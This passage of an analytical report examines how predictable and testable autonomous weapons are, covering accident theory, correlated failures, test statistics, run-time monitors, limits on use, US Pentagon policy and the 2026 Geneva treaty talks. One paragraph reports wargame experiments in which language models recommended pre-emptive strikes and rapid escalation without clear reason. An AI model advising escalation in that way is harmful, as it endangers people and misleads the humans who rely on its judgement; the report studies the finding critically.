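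His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down as designed but stayed hot. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Its indicator failed to warn the operators.

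The opening sequence took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but the combination was very hard to foresee.

Perrow's conclusion partly follows from arithmetic. If an air-defence system has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error each time it observes a friendly aircraft, two million observations give it an 86 per cent chance of at least one. The Patriot batteries in Iraq made millions of such observations. But a commander can't work out from this when the accident will happen, or whether better training could make it ten times rarer. A theory that predicts an accident "eventually" is hard to disprove, because a long safe period may only mean that the accident hasn't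 happened yet.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful answer in the 1980s. They studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer serious accidents than seemed likely for such complex systems. On a carrier, crew members check each other's work, junior sailors can stop a landing if they see danger, and in an emergency decisions tend to pass to whoever understands the problem best. The crews also practise constantly and treat small mistakes as warnings.

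In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the handling of American nuclear weapons, where one would expect the same care, and found a series of dangerous near misses. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than the rival theory did.

Both sides have a point, but the Berkeley findings are harder to apply to a weapon after launch. A careful unit can check its software, train its operators and report odd behaviour, all of which would have helped the Patriot crews. But a carrier's safety depends on people who can notice something strange and stop the operation, and nobody can do this for an autonomous weapon that is out of contact. Carrier crews also get practice by landing aircraft every day, while a peacetime unit gets none against a real enemy trying to make its machines fail.

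### One flaw in 100 machines

The risk of losing a whole force depends on whether its machines fail separately or together. Suppose a commander sends out 100 machines, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. On average one fails per mission, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same mission is about one in 13 million. If instead one flaw disables all 100 in 1 per cent of missions, the average loss is the same, but the commander can lose the whole force at once.

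The shared flaw is also harder to notice beforehand. With independent faults, at least one machine fails on 63 per cent of missions, so the mechanics soon know about the problem. With the shared flaw, the force has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 missions without losing any machines, and its record looks better until it loses them all.

Spare machines help only against independent faults. Splitting a force of 100 machines evenly between two designs with separate flaws cuts the chance of losing the whole force on a mission from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But it raises the chance of losing exactly half to about 2 per cent, and the unit needs two sets of spare parts and training. The split makes sense if 50 machines can do the job, but not if it takes 90.

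The designs must also not be vulnerable to the same event. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Having several generators protected the plant against one breaking down, but they stood on low ground, where a single wave could flood them. Two drone designs that rely on the same satellite signal have a similar weakness.

Shared failures have already happened in military machines. Computers failed on all eight F-22s at the date line, and the 30 American drone boats that idled together in May 2025 were running the same software. Neither case involved a weapon firing at the wrong target. Scharre warns that a fleet of autonomous weapons could turn on its own side together, which he calls "mass fratricide", but his argument is theoretical. Real fleets also usually fall between the two extremes in the example, because a flaw affects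 only the machines that meet the conditions that trigger it.

### People are unpredictable too

Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because they are idiosyncratic. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same one at the same moment. That is true, but soldiers share training, equipment and orders, so their errors are not independent either. The Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the system.

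Some human unpredictability is valuable. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by video toward a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. His commanders would presumably have wanted him to do this, though they could not have predicted it.

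The freedom to depart from rules can also frighten commanders. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. A rule-coded system would have passed on the warning, but another officer might have done so too. If the missiles had been real, Petrov's judgement would have been disastrous.

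People also disobey for worse reasons, such as panic or revenge, and sometimes commit atrocities. Machines do not act from anger or fear. But a commander can ask a lieutenant before a mission what he would do if he met refugees, and judge the answer from years of knowing people. Machine errors can be much stranger than human ones. Scharre describes neural networks that identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. So it is fairer to say that people and machines are unpredictable in different ways than that people are more predictable.

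### Planning and working with friendly forces

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that mobility makes it harder for an operator to predict where and when an autonomous weapon will attack. A loitering weapon flying at 50 metres a second for two and a half hours covers 450 kilometres. Whoever launches it against radars must judge whether attacking them is acceptable in general across the area it flies over, for as long as it flies, even though one of them may turn out to be beside a hospital.

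Friendly forces also have to plan around the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allied systems. An ally may not know the system's rules, so even two well-tested machines can interfere with each other.

A faulty weapon can disrupt an operation without firing at anyone. Scharre credits UNIDIR researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer obeys its owner. Troops would have to stay out of its reach, as if someone had mined the area by accident. This is still mostly hypothetical for armed machines, but the drone boat that capsized its towboat off California caused similar disruption on a small scale.

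### Who is responsible?

If nobody could have predicted an unlawful attack, it may be unclear who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that people are to blame for an event only if they had some ability to predict and control it.

The best-known military version is Robert Sparrow's, described in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, with no targeting error. The aircraft forms its own reasons and learns from experience, so it is a poor model of a rule-coded weapon. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a more relevant case, in which everyone takes reasonable care but an unforeseen interaction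 between a weapon and its surroundings leads to an unlawful attack.

An error is much easier to guard against if it was foreseeable. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a targeting camera that mistakes trees for civilians in tests, which soldiers would then know to watch for. If an infrared sensor instead mistook a cluster of radiators for people, and this had never come up in testing, soldiers might have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

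The gap is often narrower than it looks, because a commander who could not foresee the radiators may still have known that the weapon was poorly tested in towns, and can be responsible for taking that risk. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, states have also affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle makes a person answerable for an attack, but does not establish that the person could have prevented it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some ethical objections to autonomous weapons also apply to older weapons, but he still considers autonomous weapons problematic because they are not predictable enough.

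### Escalation between states

An error that may kill the wrong people in wartime may start a war if it happens during a crisis. Scharre points out that nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot come back and launching it is already a decision to attack. A reusable drone could patrol a tense border for weeks. If it were allowed to fire by itself, its owner would have delegated the decision to start fighting as well as the choice of target. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it when its government wanted no attack.

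The other side would then have to interpret what happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that military errors can look deliberate, and argues that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could together lead to escalation. The two patrol programs that kept adding boats would cause this problem even without firing, because each government would see only the other's build-up.

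The evidence for machines escalating against each other comes mainly from outside war. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. American regulators found that an automated program had sold a large number of shares unusually fast, and that high-speed trading programs had then driven the price down. Other researchers disputed this explanation, and prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but most analyses agree that trading programs at least made the crash worse. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts when prices fall too fast, but two armies have no regulator who can stop a battle between them.

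Experiments with language models are more directly related to military decisions, but they are still artificial. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in planning scenarios run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, models tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. Those models are now old, and giving advice in an exercise is very different from controlling a patrol drone.

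Uncrewed machines may also make some crises easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been harder if a pilot had died. But the drone was the target in this case, and people had hours to think after it was shot down. The other side may have much less time if an autonomous drone fires first.

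A telephone call might help a government explain that its drone has malfunctioned, but a government that ordered the attack could give the same explanation. The 1983 false alarm shows the difficulty. The Soviet Union could have used its hotline to ask Washington whether the missiles were real, but the Americans would hardly have admitted to a real attack, so the Soviets would have learned very little from a denial.

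## How far can testing and limits on use contain the risk?

Testing can show that a machine rarely fails in conditions like those of the tests. People can keep it close to those conditions, and reduce the harm when it fails, by limiting where and when they use it and what they use it against. Both testing and limits work less well when the software changes every few weeks and an enemy is looking for a case that nobody tested.

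### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the *95 per cent upper limit* on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is not small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

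If 300 flights produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or about 4,700 if the test allows one. SANDO's 18 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 15 per cent.

Ten small drones flying eight hours a day could complete 3,000 flights of 20 minutes each, or 1,000 hours in total, in under two weeks. If each trial used up a $500,000 interceptor, 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 billion. To support an error rate of one in a million, an air-defence battery would need about three million observations of friendly aircraft without a mistake. Patriot batteries had millions of chances to make such a mistake in Iraq, but only because they were already being used in a war.

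### New software, new ground and an opponent who learns

The calculation applies only to the software version that flew. If a unit updates its drones every week and can fly 100 trials between updates, the upper limit for each version is about 3 per cent, however long the unit keeps testing. Engineers can reasonably count older flights if a change is small and clearly can't affect what those flights tested. But small changes can matter a great deal, as when reordering two rules sent the quadcopter into a real forbidden zone.

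Trials also have to represent the mission. The quadcopter's thousand clean flights support a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but only over farmland. Testing across five types of terrain, four types of weather and three levels of jamming involves 60 combinations, so 3,000 trials allow only 50 for each. Fifty clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6 per cent.

Trial results are even less reliable as a guide when the opponent adapts, because there is no fixed failure rate to estimate. Suppose 20 teams of soldiers each spend a day trying to fool a drone, and none succeeds. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance that another such team would succeed is at most about 14 per cent. A real enemy may have six months and a captured drone to take apart, so its chance of success could be far higher.

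### What different tests can reveal

| Method | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare combinations of known conditions, and old cases that a software change has broken | Anything its programmers left out |
| Field trials | Faults in real sensors, motors and radios, and between one company's software and another's | Rare failures and hostile tricks |
| Opposing-force exercises | Deception, jamming and confused crews | Methods that the real enemy has kept secret |
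| Monitoring after deployment | Real conditions, and how they change | Errors that nobody records or reports |

A simulator might run a million flights overnight without a failure, which would put the failure rate inside the simulator below about 3 in a million. If one real mission in 100 involves something the simulator lacks, such as smoke that a laser sensor registers as solid, those flights provide no evidence about how the system would perform on that mission. Simulation is more useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work.

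Field trials include conditions and faults that the simulator's programmers didn't think of. Large exercises, like the one in which the US Navy's 30 drone boats idled, also show whether separately designed systems work together. In opposing-force exercises, some participants try to make the machine fail. The Marines who somersaulted or hid under a box exposed a weakness that thousands more recordings of Marines walking normally would not have revealed. But safety rules and the needs of nearby airports often prevent troops from jamming at full strength in such exercises.

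Monitoring after deployment can quickly produce more data than any test programme. A hundred drones flying ten missions a day complete 3,000 missions in three days. But failures in deployment affect real people, and the data has to reach someone who can act on it. The data on false Patriot tracks in Jordan did not.

### Monitors that take over

Engineers can also rely less on test results by adding a *run-time monitor*, a small program that checks the machine as it operates and switches control to a simpler backup when the main software is about to break a limit. The backup might only be able to brake and hover, so it is simple enough to test thoroughly or verify mathematically, however complex the main software is. The F-16's ground-avoidance software works similarly, but it takes over from the pilot instead of from other software.

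The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A drone flying towards a boundary at 10 metres a second, with a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the problem and hand over control, the drone travels another 3 metres, so the handover must begin at least 13 metres from the boundary. An error of up to 5 metres in the position estimate raises this distance to 18 metres. Jamming can make the error much larger, so the monitor also needs its own way of finding the drone's position.

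Even a well-timed handover is only as safe as the backup that takes control, and a backup that is safe on a test range may be dangerous in combat. Suppose a drone's main software alone would lose ten drones in 1,000 missions. A monitor catches nine of those ten cases and hands control to a backup that makes the drone hover, but it also does this unnecessarily on 50 other missions. On the test range, the backup loses the drone in 1 per cent of handovers, so total losses fall to about 1.6 per 1,000 missions. In combat, a hovering drone is an easy target and the backup loses it in 20 per cent of handovers, so total losses rise to about 13 per 1,000, more than the ten lost without the monitor.

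Several backup actions would help, such as hovering over friendly ground and flying on over enemy troops. But the monitor would then have to detect which situation the aircraft is in, and software that can do this reliably is no longer small or simple.

### Limits on use

| Limit | Failure it helps contain | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks in places that nobody has assessed | The machine must know its own position, which jamming can corrupt |
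| Duration | Surroundings that change after launch | The weapon may run out of time before a target appears |
| Targets | Attacks on people or types of object that nobody intended | Decoys may pass, and real threats outside the list will not |
| Speed | Obstacles detected too late | The machine spends longer under fire |
| Human approval | A wrong target, or a right one at the wrong time | No attack without a link, and delay when seconds matter |
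| Human supervision | The same error repeated many times | No veto without a link, and the first attack may come too soon to stop |

A loitering weapon that flies at 50 metres a second and searches a strip 2 kilometres wide covers 900 square kilometres in two and a half hours. If the region has one civilian transmitter per 1,000 square kilometres that the weapon would mistake for an enemy radar, it will come across an average of 0.9 such transmitters in that time. A ten-minute limit reduces the area to 60 square kilometres and the average to 0.06. But it also makes the weapon much less useful, because the main reason to use one is to wait for a hidden radar to switch on.

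A time limit has an advantage over an area limit when the enemy is jamming, because the weapon needs only a clock to obey it. A weapon flying at 50 metres a second for ten minutes can't travel more than 30 kilometres through the air, even if its software has miscalculated its position, though wind can carry it somewhat farther over the ground. The weapon also needs a safe way to end its flight when time runs out, or the time limit becomes another bad fail-safe.

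Human approval can catch errors that the machine can't recognise, provided the person has better information and enough time to use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that supervision often turns into rubber-stamping because operators trust the machine too much and have too little time. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

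Five seconds may be too short, since the F-15E crew took about nine to steer their bomb away from the church. But more time doesn't always help. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and looking longer at the same wrong label might not have changed their decision. What the operator can see probably matters more than the number of seconds. The proposed exemption is understandable, because if 20 drones arrive within a minute, an operator who spends five seconds on each can assess only 12. But the exemption would also cover weapons like Patriot, which have already killed friendly aircrew.

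If a weapon can't attack without human approval, an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming the link to its operator. If it attacks whenever no answer arrives, jamming removes the human check. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that a lost link is the strongest military argument for autonomy, and also the situation in which nobody can correct a mistake. Terminal guidance avoids some of this difficulty because the pilot chooses the target before the link fails, but it doesn't help with targets that appear afterwards.

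### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Testing must also show that the weapon completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or ask the operator, and if jamming cuts the link to the operator, it can only stop. Displays must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Patriot's ambiguous order to bring launchers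 to ready would probably have failed that requirement.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. It requires a senior official to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single number would make little sense for weapons ranging from small drones to missile batteries, but without a threshold for each weapon, a programme manager can't tell whether 300 trials without a failure are enough.

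Changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests need testing too. A new mode of operation needs its own tests, and a change to the permitted switches between modes may require testing the whole system again. This rule is sensible for finite-state machines because adding a sixth mode to a drone with five raises the number of possible switches from 20 to 30, and any of the new ones could affect behaviour that engineers had already tested.

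Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in urgent cases. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, recorded in AGORA, covers notification of these waivers.

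Some weapons don't need the senior reviews. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Patriot would probably qualify, although it would still need ordinary testing. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, which would include the drone boat that capsized its towboat, if it carried no weapons.

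### Revision in 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. Unless the Pentagon has issued a replacement since then, the 2023 text remains in force.

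A yearly review makes sense for software that changes this fast, but the contents of the update matter more than its timing. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a revision could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change in Trump's memorandum, though he was judging the memorandum itself and not the revision that might follow it.

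Other Pentagon documents point towards less human approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing the present.

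Congress has considered firmer rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved detailed provisions in its 2026 defence bill, while the House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. It calls the Senate provisions' path to becoming law uncertain.

A supplier can also limit how the military uses its software. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying they weren't reliable enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The limit therefore addresses a possible future use and would not affect a rule-coded weapon like Patriot.

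### Who does the testing?

The directive relies heavily on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and directs data collection after weapons enter service. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. This leaves fewer people outside the armed services to check whether tests are realistic as the number of autonomous systems grows. It doesn't mean that testing fell by half, because the services run most of the tests.

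Newer policies try to make approvals faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on weapons that stop drones. Under the order, a service that faces the same threat as another must use that service's existing test results, and officials must grant interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

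Reusing test results is sensible when the software and surroundings are the same, and waiting for perfect evidence can also kill people. But officials may treat a test in an empty desert as evidence about a crowded airport. Interim approval is easier to defend if it tightly limits the area and targets, and if someone collects enough data to justify relaxing those limits.

A separate software policy, also from September, connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. This should help engineers check every version against old cases. But automated checks can't replace an opposing force, because they test only for tricks that somebody has already recorded.

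Hegseth has also started Project Agincourt, which will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to buy in large numbers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project leaders' promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The principle is good, but a competition with few trials can reward luck. If 20 drones make ten attempts each, with a 70 per cent chance of success on every attempt, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one drone will succeed in all ten. The winner should therefore repeat the test before anyone buys thousands of that model.

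### The 2026 treaty talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Governments have been discussing one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 5 September 2026, they agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as the basis for rules. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* called it a significant step.

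The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), late changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations.

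Those deletions matter because a weapon can meet a broad requirement for human judgement at launch and still behave in ways its operator couldn't foresee. Requiring reliability would at least have raised the question of how many trials are enough. But an undefined word such as "predictable" might have achieved little, since states could have disagreed about whether it meant a drone's exact route or its average results.

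The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The expert group can recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but nobody has committed to adopting one.

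The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and Russian procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

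Counts of supporters vary. Human Rights Watch listed 76 states in September, 70 of them members of the convention, while reports in November counted nearly 100 or more than 100. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These totals measure different things, because a state can vote for a resolution without belonging to the convention or insisting that the result be binding.

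The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Supporters could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as states did for landmines in 1997, so that no single government could block it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they might stay out of this one too. Compliance would also be hard to check, because whether a drone waits for approval can depend on a software setting that an inspector can't see from outside.
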